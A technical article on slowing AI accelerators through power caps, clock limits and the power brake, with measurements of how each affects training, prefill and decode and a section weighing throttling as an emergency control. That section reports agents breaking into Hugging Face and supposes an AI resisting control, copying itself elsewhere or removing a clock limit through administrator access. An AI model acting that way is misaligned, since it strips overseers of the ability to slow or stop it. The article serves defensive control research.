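# Throttling AI accelerators through power caps, clock limits and firmware controls

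## What throttling an AI accelerator means

An AI accelerator is a chip that does most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). Throttling an accelerator means making it run slower without switching it off. Accelerators routinely throttle themselves to stay within heat and power limits, and the companies that operate them can also slow them on purpose, often with a single command. Some researchers now want to use throttling for safety. If an AI system began to act against its developers' intentions, slowing the chips it runs on might give people time to work out what was happening.

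How much a throttle slows a model depends heavily on what the model is doing. Because of how the chips are designed, the same setting can halve the speed of one task and leave another almost unchanged.

### Chips, servers and data centres

*How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes a modern GPU as a set of compute cores that specialise in multiplying matrices, attached to a block of fast memory. A language model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which are stored in that memory. The cores fetch the weights and multiply them with other numbers that represent the text. A chip's speed therefore depends mainly on how fast the cores can calculate and how fast the memory can supply them with numbers. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU, can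 perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and supply 4.8 trillion bytes a second from memory, at a rated power of 700 watts.

Accelerators rarely work alone, and a common server holds eight of them. *POLCA* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the eight-GPU machines it studied at Microsoft, the GPUs accounted for about half of the power set aside for the server. Newer chips draw more. The *hardware overview* from Vultr, a server rental company, lists up to 1,000 watts under load and about 140 watts at idle for each GPU in an eight-GPU B200 machine. Servers stand in racks, and in some recent designs the whole rack works as one machine. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, for example, links 72 GPUs to a shared pool of memory.

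A data centre houses many such racks on a fixed power budget, which depends on its generators and its contracts with electricity suppliers. Operators (the cloud companies or AI laboratories that run the servers) want to install more servers than that budget could support at full power, since the servers rarely all reach peak power at the same time. This is safe only if they can slow the chips when total power use approaches the limit. Today's throttling controls do this in data centres, and nobody designed them with a misbehaving AI in mind.

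### Training, prefill and decode

Training sets a model's weights. Software runs large amounts of data through the model, adjusts the weights a little, and repeats this many times, often across thousands of GPUs that have to exchange their results at every step. Patel and colleagues describe each step as a phase of heavy computation and a phase of heavy communication. The chips move through these phases in unison, so the power draw of the whole training cluster rises and falls with them.

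Inference, the use of a trained model, has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the prompt and can process all its tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Patel and colleagues recorded the power draw of GPUs serving several models and found that every request began with a spike during prefill, often above the chip's rated power and generally shorter than a second, followed by a long stretch of lower, steadier power during decode.

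Decode takes up most of inference time. Ma and colleagues count AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many turns, among the uses that decode dominates. An emergency measure aimed at such an agent would therefore have to slow decode, which is the harder phase to slow.

### Clock, voltage and power

A chip's cores work in time with a clock signal and can do a fixed amount of arithmetic per tick, so their peak speed is proportional to the clock's frequency. An H200's core clock can run at up to 1,980 megahertz, or 1.98 billion ticks a second. At 990 megahertz, the chip can do at most half as much arithmetic each second. The memory has a separate clock, which stays at its rated speed when an operator lowers the core clock.

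Power follows a steeper rule. To a good approximation,

$$P \approx P_{\text{fixed}} + k\,V^2 f$$

where $f$ is the frequency, $V$ the voltage of the cores and $k$ a constant for a given chip and task. The second term is the dynamic power, the part that goes into switching transistors on and off. A higher frequency leaves each transistor less time to switch, so it calls for a higher voltage, and the voltage enters as a square. Suppose that a chip's clock falls by 20 per cent and its voltage by 10 per cent. The dynamic power falls to 0.9² × 0.8, or about 65 per cent of what it was: a 35 per cent saving for a loss of at most 20 per cent in speed. Going the other way, the last few hundred megahertz cost the most power for the least gain.

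*Energy and Power Efficiency for Applications on the Latest NVIDIA Technology* (Gray, 2024) shows the effect of lowering the clock speed on an H100, the H200's predecessor. A molecular simulation used 32 per cent less GPU energy at 1,200 megahertz than at 1,980. Energy is power multiplied by time, so power must have fallen by a larger factor than the running time grew.

The fixed term limits this effect. It covers the memory and everything else on the board whose power draw does not follow the core clock. Ma and colleagues found that during decode, a clock five times lower reduced power by a factor of only about 1.5. Gray measured a server whose other components drew about the same power regardless of the GPU clock. Power is therefore a poor measure of speed. A data centre ordered to run at half power could run its models at well above or well below half speed, depending on the chips and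 their work.

### Memory-bound and compute-bound work

Engineers predict how a chip's speed will respond to its clock with the roofline model, which Jacob Austin and colleagues (2025) explain in How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*. Any piece of work requires some number of arithmetic operations and some number of bytes from memory. If the chip can calculate and move data at the same time, the work takes roughly as long as the slower of the two:

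$$T \approx \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

Work is compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer and memory-bound if the data transfer does. The dividing line is the ratio of the chip's two speeds. For the H200 it is 989 trillion divided by 4.8 trillion, or about 206 operations per byte. Work that needs fewer operations than this for each byte it moves leaves the cores idle part of the time. (The H100 has slower memory, and its line lies near 300.)

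Prefill is typically limited by compute, and decode by memory bandwidth. To process one token, the cores must fetch every two-byte weight in a matrix and use it for one multiplication and one addition, or about one operation per byte. If the chip processes many tokens together, from one long prompt or from many users, it fetches each weight once and uses it for all of them, so it performs more operations per byte. The table applies the formula to one 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix on an H200, at full clock and at half clock.

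| Tokens processed together | Operations per byte | Data transfer | Arithmetic at full clock | Total at full clock | Total at half clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (decode for one user) | about 1 | 28 µs | 0.14 µs | 28 µs | 28 µs |
| 32 (decode for 32 users) | about 32 | 28 µs | 4.3 µs | 28 µs | 28 µs |
| 4,096 (prefill of a long prompt) | about 2,050 | 56 µs | 556 µs | 556 µs | 1,112 µs |

Halving the clock doubles prefill time but leaves decode time unchanged. Training, like prefill, processes large batches of tokens together, so its matrix multiplications also slow down when the clock is lowered.

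A deep enough cut to the core clock would slow decode too, because the threshold above which work is compute-bound falls with the clock. An H200's threshold is about 103 operations per byte at half clock and about 21 at a tenth, which would make even the 32-user case compute-bound. Ma and colleagues measured slowdowns that began at higher clocks than the ideal model predicts. They also counted about 8 operations per byte for decode with a single user, since the hardware pads small multiplications with useless work. The boundary is also blurred. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an older Nvidia chip, the A100, and saw work change from decode-like to prefill-like behaviour somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens per batch.

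### What counts as throttling

Three controls on present-day chips fit the definition. A power cap limits how many watts an accelerator may draw, and the chip lowers its clock only when it would otherwise exceed that limit. A clock limit sets a maximum or fixed core frequency, regardless of power draw. The power brake is a hardware signal that drops the chip to a very low clock within seconds to prevent electrical overload. NVIDIA's *NvmlClocksEventReasons*, a list of reasons why a GPU may be running below its top clock, includes all three as well as excessive heat, and describes the power brake as cutting core clocks by a factor of two or more. The list also includes idleness, which does not count as throttling here because lowering an idle chip's clock slows no one's work.

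Throttling differs from switching a chip off, which ends everything the chip was doing, harmful or not. It is more easily confused with limits on users' requests, partly because the terms overlap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) defines rate limiting as quotas on requests, tokens or compute for each organisation, user or access key, and describes it as a form of "capability throttling". These quotas apply when customers send requests to a platform. They do not affect a training run, or a model that an AI laboratory runs internally without going through that platform. A hardware throttle slows everything running on the chip, including the harmless work of every tenant (a customer who rents accelerators from an operator) whose chips it covers.

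An operator could also cap the number of copies of a model that run at once. Fifty copies at full speed produce as much as a hundred at half speed, so a cap can reduce total output as much as a throttle does. But the remaining copies still run at full speed under a cap, whereas halving each copy's speed gives a person trying to follow it twice as much time between steps.

### The case for throttling in an emergency

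There is no single off button for AI. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that companies can turn off individual servers, but that powerful systems run across many machines at once. It also describes the procedure OpenAI set up after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An automated monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

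A throttle could help over intervals such as half an hour, in which a fast system can do a lot. Ma and Forzani, who work at Princeton University, argue that a complete shutdown suits a threat that is certain and severe, but that an AI model's intentions are usually unclear. They want a response that can become stronger as suspicion grows. A slowed model must either take longer to produce work of the same quality, which gives people time to investigate, or be replaced by a smaller, less capable model that can keep up the pace. At a quarter of its normal speed, an agent does only seven and a half minutes' worth of its normal thinking in half an hour. The throttle would not slow programs that the agent had already started on ordinary processors or on other people's computers.

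Existing controls are graded and reversible, two of the properties this argument depends on. In Patel and colleagues' study, Nvidia's A100s accepted any power cap from 100 to 400 watts and core clocks from 0.2 to 1.4 gigahertz. Throttling can be reversed on other companies' chips too. AMD's manual page *GPU violations* gives one command that returns the clocks to their default. An operator who throttles on a false alarm loses some output but can restore full speed afterwards. The most drastic alternatives would do far more harm. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, reserves the shutdown of power grids and other critical infrastructure for the gravest cases, because it would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that practical control requires that people can interrupt the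 dangerous components while essential functions continue.

Reversibility also has a drawback. Gruetzemacher separates accidents, such as automated systems that drive one another into a spiral, from incidents in which an AI deliberately resists control. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which slow or disconnect systems, allow an investigation and then restore service. A throttle fits that description well. Against a deliberate adversary, he wants each measure to stay in force until people have verified that the threat is gone, because lifting it early would restore the original danger. A throttled adversary is also still running, and might use the time to copy itself elsewhere. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that shutting down an AI is fairly simple while it is confined to data centres and much harder once it has spread to personal computers.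 The same is true of slowing it. Throttling therefore looks most useful early, when evidence is limited and the system is still on chips that its operator controls.

Ma and Forzani also assume that the limits in their proposal sit inside the chip, out of reach of any software, so that neither the AI nor an unauthorised person can lift them. Present-day controls do not provide this protection. An administrator can set a clock limit with one command, and someone with the administrator's access, possibly including an AI agent, can remove it with another.

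Whether throttling could serve as a milder alternative to switching AI systems off depends on how much each control slows training, prefill and decode, and how fast a throttle can reach a whole fleet of accelerators. It also depends on who controls the throttle, whether the operator, the manufacturer or a government, and who can undo it.

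## Power caps and when they slow a model

A power cap is a limit in watts that the operator sets and the chip enforces. NVIDIA's GPUs do this in firmware. *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles* (Narayanaswamy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) lists a "Total GPU Power" controller among several algorithms that keep the chip within its heat and power limits, including any that users and administrators set.

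The chip measures its own power draw and lowers its core clock if the draw exceeds the cap. When the draw falls, the chip raises the clock again. The cap has no effect on work that never reaches it, which includes a good deal of AI work.

### How a cap sets the clock

Let $P(x)$ be the power that a particular job draws when the cores run at frequency $x$. Under a cap of $C$ watts, the chip settles at roughly

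$$f = \max\{\,x : f_{\min} \le x \le f_{\max},\ P(x) \le C\,\}$$

that is, at the highest clock that keeps the job under the ceiling. A job that draws less than $C$ at full clock runs exactly as it would with no cap. A job that draws more runs at whatever lower clock brings it down to $C$. And if it draws more than $C$ even at the chip's lowest clock, no frequency satisfies the condition, so the chip stays at the lowest clock and exceeds its cap.

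*Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) recorded both clocks of an H200 under a series of power caps. The core clock fell while the memory clock stayed essentially the same. A cap therefore slows a model as a clock limit does, by lowering the core clock, except that the chip rather than the operator picks the frequency, based on how much power the job needs.

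The power a program needs can depend on the data it processes. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, found that filling a benchmark's arrays with random numbers instead of constants could change its power draw by up to 100 watts, because random data makes the transistors switch more often. Under a tight cap, the same program could therefore run at different speeds on different data.

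### The permitted range

Operators must set an NVIDIA GPU's power cap between the minimum and maximum that the chip reports, according to the manual for nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool for controlling its GPUs. Colangelo and colleagues treat 200 to 700 watts as the full operating range of the H200.

A power cap can slow a chip only until its cores reach their lowest supported clock. Ujeniya and colleagues ran a memory-bound test program on H200s under a 200-watt cap. At full speed, the memory alone could draw about 220 watts. The cores dropped to their minimum of 345 megahertz, but the chip still drew about 250 watts because it had no other way to reduce its power. The H100, whose slower memory draws about 125 watts at most, stayed within the same cap and kept its full memory speed.

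At 345 megahertz an H200 runs at about a sixth of its top clock of 1,980, so a cap can slow pure arithmetic by a factor of 5.7 at most. The real factor is smaller, because heavy work runs below the top clock to begin with. Ma and colleagues recorded 1.5 to 1.6 gigahertz for the matrix multiplications in prefill under a 600-watt limit, and from there the lowest clock is only about 4.5 times slower. Decode has more protection. By the roofline rule, work that needs fewer than about 36 operations per byte would still be waiting on memory at 345 megahertz, and decode for a single user needs about one. (The rule is a little too generous here, since Ujeniya and colleagues found that the H200's memory bandwidth itself suffered under caps of 300 watts and below.)

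A GPU power cap also doesn't limit the power drawn by the rest of the server. In *Maximizing Power-Constrained Supercomputing Throughput*, Ding, Antepara and colleagues used machines with four A100s and another 740 watts reserved for the processor, network cards and other parts. Capping every GPU at its minimum of 100 watts, a quarter of its rating, lowers the machine's maximum draw only by about half, from 2,340 watts to 1,140.

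### Decode under a cap

Ma and colleagues tested how power caps affect decode on a single H200, using five caps from 280 to 700 watts. They served between 1 and 32 users at once and generated from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens for each. The five models each had about four billion parameters but differed in how they keep track of earlier text. Two used standard attention, which stores a record of every previous token (the KV cache) and rereads it at each step. One used a compressed version of that cache. The other two, based on Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2, replaced most of their attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size summary.

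The caps had almost no effect on most of this work. With one user and 1,000 tokens of output, one of the standard models drew 211 watts under the 280-watt cap and 215 watts under the 700-watt cap, with the clock at 1,830 megahertz both times. The same was true for a single user up to 32,000 tokens, and for batches of users up to about 1,000 tokens each. In all these runs the chip drew at most 292 watts, and throughput changed by less than 3 per cent over the whole range of caps.

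The exception was a large batch that ran for a long time. Each step then had to read a KV cache that had grown with the text, core speed began to matter, and power draw rose, almost reaching the chip's 700-watt rating in the attention models. In this case, a 280-watt cap cut throughput by up to 44 per cent, but it did not slow the Gated DeltaNet model.

These results probably understate the effect of a cap on a commercial service. The models were small, and the serving software ran in a mode that leaves the GPU briefly idle while the main processor launches the next operation. Ma and colleagues note that removing these pauses would raise the power draw towards the cap. Larger models can also draw more power. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) split a 27-billion-parameter model across two RTX PRO 6000 cards from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation and gave it mathematics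 problems one at a time. The model generated about 48 tokens a second under caps of 600, 500 and 400 watts per card. At 300 watts, the speed fell by a factor of 3.1, to about 15.

Each card drew about 420 watts on this job when no cap limited it, so the 500- and 600-watt caps had no effect. The 400-watt cap reduced the cards' power without slowing the model, because the cores had been waiting on memory and had speed to spare. By 300 watts, the cores had no spare speed left.

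So a cap can be active without slowing the model. A decode job can be capped somewhat below the power it naturally draws with almost no loss of speed. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, call the lower edge of this range a cliff and measured it for a 235-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA's B200. Throughput was flat down to a cap of about 430 watts, but 36 per cent lower at 350 watts. The drop is probably steep because the memory and the rest of the board keep drawing nearly the same power, so almost every watt the cap removes has to come from the cores.

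The width of the band varies with the hardware. Jiang, Chowdhary and colleagues (2026), in *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation for Inference*, ran an eight-billion-parameter model on AMD's MI300X, a 750-watt chip, under caps from 400 watts upwards. Decode sped up steadily as the cap rose to about 600 watts, then levelled off at 1.3 to 1.5 times its speed at 400. The 400-watt cap therefore slowed decode by roughly a quarter to a third.

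### Prefill and training under a cap

Compute-bound work slows much more under a power cap. In the same AMD tests, prefill ran up to 1.8 times as fast with 1.87 times the power, so the 400-watt cap cut its speed by as much as 44%. Ujeniya and colleagues found that large matrix multiplications drew all the power allowed at every cap setting. Between 700 and 500 watts, each 100-watt reduction in the cap lowered speed by about a tenth. Below 400 watts, the losses were considerably larger.

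The best evidence on training comes from Colangelo and colleagues, who work at Emerald AI, a company that helps data centres reduce their power use when the electricity grid is under strain. They trained or fine-tuned four open models on clusters of 8, 16 and 32 H200s, in 131 runs of about half an hour each, with caps from 200 to 700 watts per chip. For every job they calculated an index of how much power it gave up for each bit of speed it lost:

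$$\text{index} = \text{average over caps of } \frac{1 - P/P_{\max}}{1 - T/T_{\max}}$$

Here $P$ is the power the GPUs drew under a given cap, $T$ is the training speed in tokens per second, and $P_{\max}$ and $T_{\max}$ are the values without a cap. An index of 1 would mean that speed fell by the same percentage as power. The jobs scored between 1.10 and 2.67, so speed always fell by a smaller percentage than power.

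The kind of model made a large difference. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few blocks of them. The accelerator's cores therefore do less arithmetic for each byte fetched, so the mixture-of-experts model is less sensitive to their clock speed. The last column below shows what the median index would imply for a 30 per cent cut in power, but this is only a rough guide because the index averages over mild and severe caps.

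| Training job | Median index | Speed lost if power falls by 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Dense models | 1.27 | about 24 per cent |
| Mixture-of-experts, pretraining | 1.43 | about 21 per cent |
| Mixture-of-experts, fine-tuning | 2.10 | about 14 per cent |

A large pretraining run is thus among the easier workloads to slow with a cap, though halving its speed requires cutting its power by more than half. The same cap will also slow some chips more than others. Ujeniya and colleagues found that the speed of matrix multiplication varied noticeably between H200s under the same cap, and one of their chips consistently drew about 10 per cent more memory power than the others. In a training run whose chips exchange results at every step, the slowest chip would limit the speed of the whole run.

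### The dispute over caps and clock limits

Engineers disagree about which control suits decode. Patel and colleagues, in their work on Microsoft's servers, preferred clock limits to power caps. Their GPUs handled prefill and decode together, and the power spikes of prefill could overshoot a cap before the chip reacted. Ma and colleagues also preferred clock limits, but for a different reason. A cap had no effect on memory-bound decode, while a clock limit saved up to 32 per cent of the energy with hardly any loss of speed.

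Kim and colleagues argue the opposite, that caps suit decode better than fixed clocks do. They work for Xenoscube, whose commercial power controller uses caps for decode, so they have an interest in that conclusion. They point out that many large services now run prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs, and that a GPU doing only decode draws steady power, without the prompt spikes that can overshoot a cap. They compared a cap set just above the point where performance drops sharply with fixed clocks on a 480-billion-parameter model. For agent-like traffic, the cap raised tokens per unit of energy by 24.1 per cent, against 17.2 per cent for the better of two clock limits. They attribute the difference to changes in the number of users, which shift the ideal clock speed. A cap lets the chip keep adjusting to those changes, whereas a fixed clock is set for one situation.

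The two sets of measurements are compatible. In the runs where Ma and colleagues found caps useless, the jobs drew about as much power as the lowest cap allowed, or less. Kim and colleagues first measured what each job drew and then set the cap 10 to 20 per cent lower, so that it would limit the job's power. Their result is also narrower than it may appear, because they compared caps only with fixed clocks, not with systems that adjust the clock continuously. Both of their main models are mixtures of experts, and in a preliminary test the gain on a dense model was about a fifth as large.

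Even a well-placed cap limited power only part of the time on some traffic. In load tests with the 235-billion-parameter model, the cap limited power 94 to 99 per cent of the time on ordinary chat requests, but only 13 to 24 per cent of the time on agent traffic with more than 32 simultaneous clients. Agents alternate between generating text and using tools, and the decode GPUs drew less power than the cap allowed much of the time. Removing the pauses between an agent's turns made the cap limit power less often, because the agents became synchronised and sent their prompts in waves.

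The dispute matters less in an emergency, because both sides are looking for the control that saves the most energy while slowing the model least, whereas an operator trying to slow a dangerous system would want the largest slowdown. On chat traffic, the power cap that ranked first for efficiency reduced throughput by 12 per cent. The lower clock limit ranked last but was the most effective throttle in the test, reducing throughput by 33 per cent.

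### What energy studies leave out

All this research aimed to save power or use it better. Colangelo and colleagues want training clusters to draw less power for a few hours when demand on the grid peaks. Ding and colleagues want to fit more computing into a fixed power supply, and calculate that caps could raise a site's total throughput by a factor of 1.8. With its energy-saving profiles, which combine a power limit with clock and memory settings, NVIDIA aims to keep the performance of important applications above 97 per cent.

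Researchers have mostly measured power caps that do little harm, and have few measurements of caps low enough to be useful in an emergency. Luo and colleagues tested only one cap below the level at which speed drops sharply. Ma and colleagues stopped at 280 watts, although the H200 accepts 200. Ding and colleagues plot speed against power and mark in red the region where speed falls faster than power, because supercomputer operators want to avoid it. An emergency throttle on decode would probably have to operate in that region, but few people have had reason to measure it.

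The caps that these studies recommend would be almost useless as throttles, so an operator would have to set a much lower one. Even the lowest permitted cap would not slow every workload. Ma and colleagues measured 150 to 215 watts for short single-user decode on an H200, which is the kind of work an AI agent does when it runs alone on a small model. A 200-watt cap would not slow some of that work.

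An operator who wanted to slow a model to, say, half speed would have to find the right cap for each model in advance. Kim and colleagues needed about an hour of automatic testing for each combination of model, number format, serving software and hardware, and they repeat the tests whenever one of these changes. Near the cliff, measurement noise can easily obscure the result. When they ran an early version of their procedure 30 times on the same system, 21 runs gave caps between 460 and 500 watts, others gave caps as high as 808 watts, and two found no usable cap. They later fixed this with repeated reference measurements. Below the cliff, the slope is so steep that changing the cap by a few watts could change the speed a lot.

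### One cap, two jobs

Suppose an operator responds to an alarm by capping every accelerator at 300 watts. An H200 running a four-billion-parameter model for a single user draws only about 200 watts, so the cap doesn't slow it. A pair of RTX PRO 6000 cards running a 27-billion-parameter model, also for a single user, slows threefold. Both jobs are decoding, and a monitoring screen would show both complying with the cap.

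The operator has throttled only the second job, since the H200 runs the first no slower under the cap. Whether a power cap leads to throttling therefore depends on what the chip is doing at the time.

How much a power cap slows a model depends on the job, even on the same pair of cards. Luo and colleagues also used their cards to answer chat requests arriving at four per second. This service used slightly less energy per token at 300 watts than at 400, so it cannot have slowed threefold. From the energy and power figures they give, its total output seems to have fallen by only about a tenth, probably because the server had spare capacity. At 400 watts it could produce about 1,500 tokens a second when requests came faster, but at four requests per second it was producing fewer than 1,200. A server that slows down can process more of the waiting requests together, which makes up for some of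 the lost speed, although each user waits longer for an answer. That longer wait may be what an operator wants if the concern is one fast-moving agent, but the cap does little to reduce the combined output of many copies.

Power readings alone do not show an operator which jobs have slowed. A draw below the cap may mean that the cap is working or that it was never needed. A reduced core clock is better evidence because it shows that something is holding the chip back, but the 400-watt result on the Blackwell cards shows that a chip can cut its power to meet a cap while the model runs at full speed. The reliable measure is the model's rate of work, in tokens per second or training steps per hour. This rate is also worth checking after the operator lifts the limit, because the command to lift it can fail. At the end of one day of testing, Kim and colleagues issued a command to clear an NVIDIA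 power profile. The command silently did nothing, and they found out only because they read the setting back before the next run.

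## Clock limits and the power brake

A clock limit sets a maximum or fixed frequency, in megahertz, for an accelerator's compute cores, and the chip lowers its voltage to match. On NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, operators can set the limit with one nvidia-smi command. *XWIND* (Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of running AI models at wind farms, reports that operators can adjust the clock in milliseconds.

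Unlike a power cap, a clock limit applies whether the chip is drawing 200 watts or 700. It covers the compute cores but not the memory, so it slows arithmetic and leaves memory bandwidth largely unchanged.

### Clock limits and caps on the same machine

With a power cap, the chip reacts after its power has risen. A clock limit acts in advance, so it is more dependable, but Patel and colleagues point out that it slows the whole job, not only the power peaks.

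*Characterizing the Impact of GPU Power Management on an Exascale System* (2025) compares power caps and clock limits on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in the United States that uses AMD's MI250X accelerators. Seven scientific programs ran under 21 power caps, from 140 to 560 watts, and 31 clock limits, from 500 to 1,700 megahertz. When the cosmology code HACC ran under a 980-megahertz limit, every GPU stayed at that frequency throughout and drew a steady 300 watts or so. Under a 360-watt cap, some GPUs climbed to 1,700 megahertz whenever the program needed less power. The clock limit reduced HACC's speed by 27 per cent on 32 machines.

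The molecular simulation program LAMMPS drew so little power that even the lowest permitted power cap hardly slowed it, but low clock limits cut its speed by more than half. A clock limit can therefore slow jobs that power caps barely affect.

Two of the other programs responded much as the roofline model predicts. Kripke, which performs only about 0.1 operations per byte, kept 94 per cent of its speed at around 1,000 megahertz. A flood simulation with about 11 operations per byte kept 77 per cent at 1,020. However, the ratio of operations to bytes does not fully predict the slowdown. Two physics programs, Cholla and Pennant, both perform between 0.6 and 0.7 operations per byte, but Cholla kept 98 per cent of its speed at 900 megahertz, while Pennant kept 81 per cent at about 1,000.

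### Decode on an H200

Ma and colleagues ran their five small language models on an H200 at five clock settings between 390 and 1,980 megahertz. The median difference in decode throughput between 1,590 and 1,980 megahertz was less than 0.1 per cent, and the lower setting was slightly faster in half the configurations.

A much deeper cut also had little effect on short answers. At 780 megahertz, which is 39 per cent of the top clock, throughput when decoding 1,000 tokens fell by about 1 per cent or less in most configurations. The largest loss was 4 per cent, for a standard-attention model serving 32 users at once. At 390 megahertz, the two standard-attention models slowed even with a single user, but the other three did not slow down. The Gated DeltaNet model stayed within 5 per cent of full speed at that clock with 32 users.

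Speed depended more on the clock when answers were longer. With at least 16 users and 16,000 tokens each, the standard-attention models needed 1,590 megahertz to stay within 5 per cent of full speed, while the model with a compressed KV cache needed 1,185. An operator could therefore slow a busy service that writes long answers with a much milder clock limit than would be needed to slow a single user's short chat.

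Part of this tolerance came from the software's pauses between operations, which took up more than half the time at full clock with 1,000 tokens of output. When the clock fell, each operation took longer, but the pauses got shorter to make up for it. Serving software can remove these pauses, for instance by recording a sequence of operations and launching it as a whole. Decode on such a service would probably start to slow at a higher clock than in these tests.

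### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one decode step needs 10 milliseconds to move data from memory and 4 milliseconds of arithmetic at 1,980 megahertz. If the chip overlaps the two completely, a step at clock $f$ (in megahertz) takes

$$T(f) = \max\left(10,\ 4 \times \frac{1980}{f}\right)\ \text{milliseconds}$$

The table compares this step with a purely compute-bound job, such as an idealised prefill.

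| Core clock | Arithmetic | Decode step | Decode speed | Compute-bound speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,980 MHz | 4.0 ms | 10.0 ms | 100% | 100% |
| 1,185 MHz | 6.7 ms | 10.0 ms | 100% | 60% |
| 990 MHz | 8.0 ms | 10.0 ms | 100% | 50% |
| 792 MHz | 10.0 ms | 10.0 ms | 100% | 40% |
| 390 MHz | 20.3 ms | 20.3 ms | 49% | 20% |

Decode runs at full speed until the clock drops below about 790 megahertz. It then slows in proportion to the clock, running at about half speed at 390 megahertz. Quarter speed would require a clock of 198 megahertz, but the H200's minimum is 345 megahertz. At that minimum, a step takes 23 milliseconds, so this job would still run at 44 per cent of its normal speed.

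Real chips overlap the two kinds of work imperfectly. With no overlap, a step would take 14 milliseconds at full clock and about 18 at 990 megahertz, a 22 per cent loss of speed. Actual decode falls between perfect overlap and none, so it begins to slow earlier and more gradually than the table shows.

Lowering the memory clock would slow decode more directly, but operators have less room to do so. In Patel and colleagues' 2023 study, the interface that lets a cloud company control NVIDIA GPUs from outside a customer's machine could limit the core clock but not the memory clock. By contrast, *PACER* (Jain, Morris and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to make prefill faster, lists memory clock settings of 1,300, 1,550 and 1,800 megahertz for AMD's MI300X. If memory bandwidth fell in proportion to the clock, the lowest setting would slow memory-bound decode by about 28 per cent at most.

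### Prefill and training

Compute-bound work has no such slack. In *GreenLLM*, a paper on saving energy in AI services, Liu, Zapater and colleagues (2025) treat prefill time as inversely proportional to the core clock. They call this a first-order assumption, and it is less accurate near the top of the clock range. As they raised an A100's clock from 210 to 1,410 megahertz, prefill performance improved steeply at first and then flattened.

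Training also slows, though by less than the clock falls. Patel and colleagues trained two language models, GPT-NeoX and Flan-T5, on a server with eight A100s, under clock limits down to 1.1 gigahertz, about a fifth below the normal top clock of 1.4 gigahertz. The limits reduced peak server power by 22 per cent and training speed by about 10 per cent. A slower core clock probably matters less while the GPUs are exchanging results. Inference requests, including both prefill and decode, slowed by at most 7 per cent over the same range.

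A mild limit can even speed a model up. Jain and colleagues, several of whom work for AMD, ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters on eight MI300X chips. For prompts of 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, they limited the core clock to 1,500 megahertz instead of the usual 2,100 and held the memory clock at 1,550. The first token arrived 9.5 per cent sooner. In a test that replayed 500 benchmark prompts at random intervals, their system adjusted the limit to the length of the prompts, and the median wait fell by 9 to 12 per cent.

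The chip's firmware adjusts the clock every millisecond or two, but many of a language model's operations are shorter than that. The clock rises during a light operation, and when a heavy one follows, power overshoots the chip's rating and a protective mechanism cuts the clock. A lower clock limit helps by avoiding the worst of these overshoots. The gain depended on the model, and DeepSeek V3.2, a mixture-of-experts model, improved by at most 1.2 per cent.

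The maximum clock on a data sheet is a poor baseline for an emergency limit. On an H200 whose 600-watt power limit already holds prefill to 1.5 or 1.6 gigahertz, a clock limit of 1.6 gigahertz would look like a 20 per cent cut from the maximum but hardly change anything. The operator needs to know how fast the chip was running before the limit was applied.

On the H200, clock limits between roughly 800 and 1,500 megahertz would slow training and prompt reading but might not slow token generation. They might therefore do little to slow an AI agent that spends most of its time generating tokens. Suppose an agent spends 10 seconds reading prompts and 90 seconds writing. Halving the clock would double the reading time but, if token generation doesn't need the higher clock, leave the writing time unchanged. The task would take 110 seconds instead of 100. A training run on the same chips would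 slow down far more.

### Clock limits on a busy service

The effect of a clock limit also depends on how many requests a service receives. Reddy and colleagues served an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on two A100s at various clocks and request rates. At a lower clock each request took longer, so more requests were in progress at once and their KV caches took up more memory. Each decode step then had more cached data to read, which slowed it further. At four requests a second, this effect made the time between tokens rise sharply below 690 megahertz. The same pattern appeared on H100s.

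A service can tolerate a falling clock speed quite well up to a point and then slow down abruptly. That point depends on traffic, so a limit that has little effect at night could cause long delays in the afternoon.

### What the power brake does

The power brake protects a data centre's electrical supply. If the servers together draw too much power, the equipment that feeds them can trip and cut them all off. Patel and colleagues designed their system at Microsoft to apply gentler clock limits first and use the brake, which takes about five seconds to act, only as a last resort.

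The brake works through an electrical signal from outside the accelerator. Graphcore's *PWRBRK function*, a manual page for one of the company's AI chips, explains that the signal is an optional part of PCIe, the standard for plugging cards into a server. The signal reaches the card through the edge connector, and the chip slows for as long as it lasts. NVIDIA gives the server's power supply as one possible source of the signal. In Patel and colleagues' design, the server's management controller, a small separate computer that supervises the machine, applies the brake. Lenovo's *GPU performance problems*, a troubleshooting page, tells owners whose GPUs run slowly to check, among other things, for a loss of power, an overheated power supply and a power-brake entry in the server's event log.

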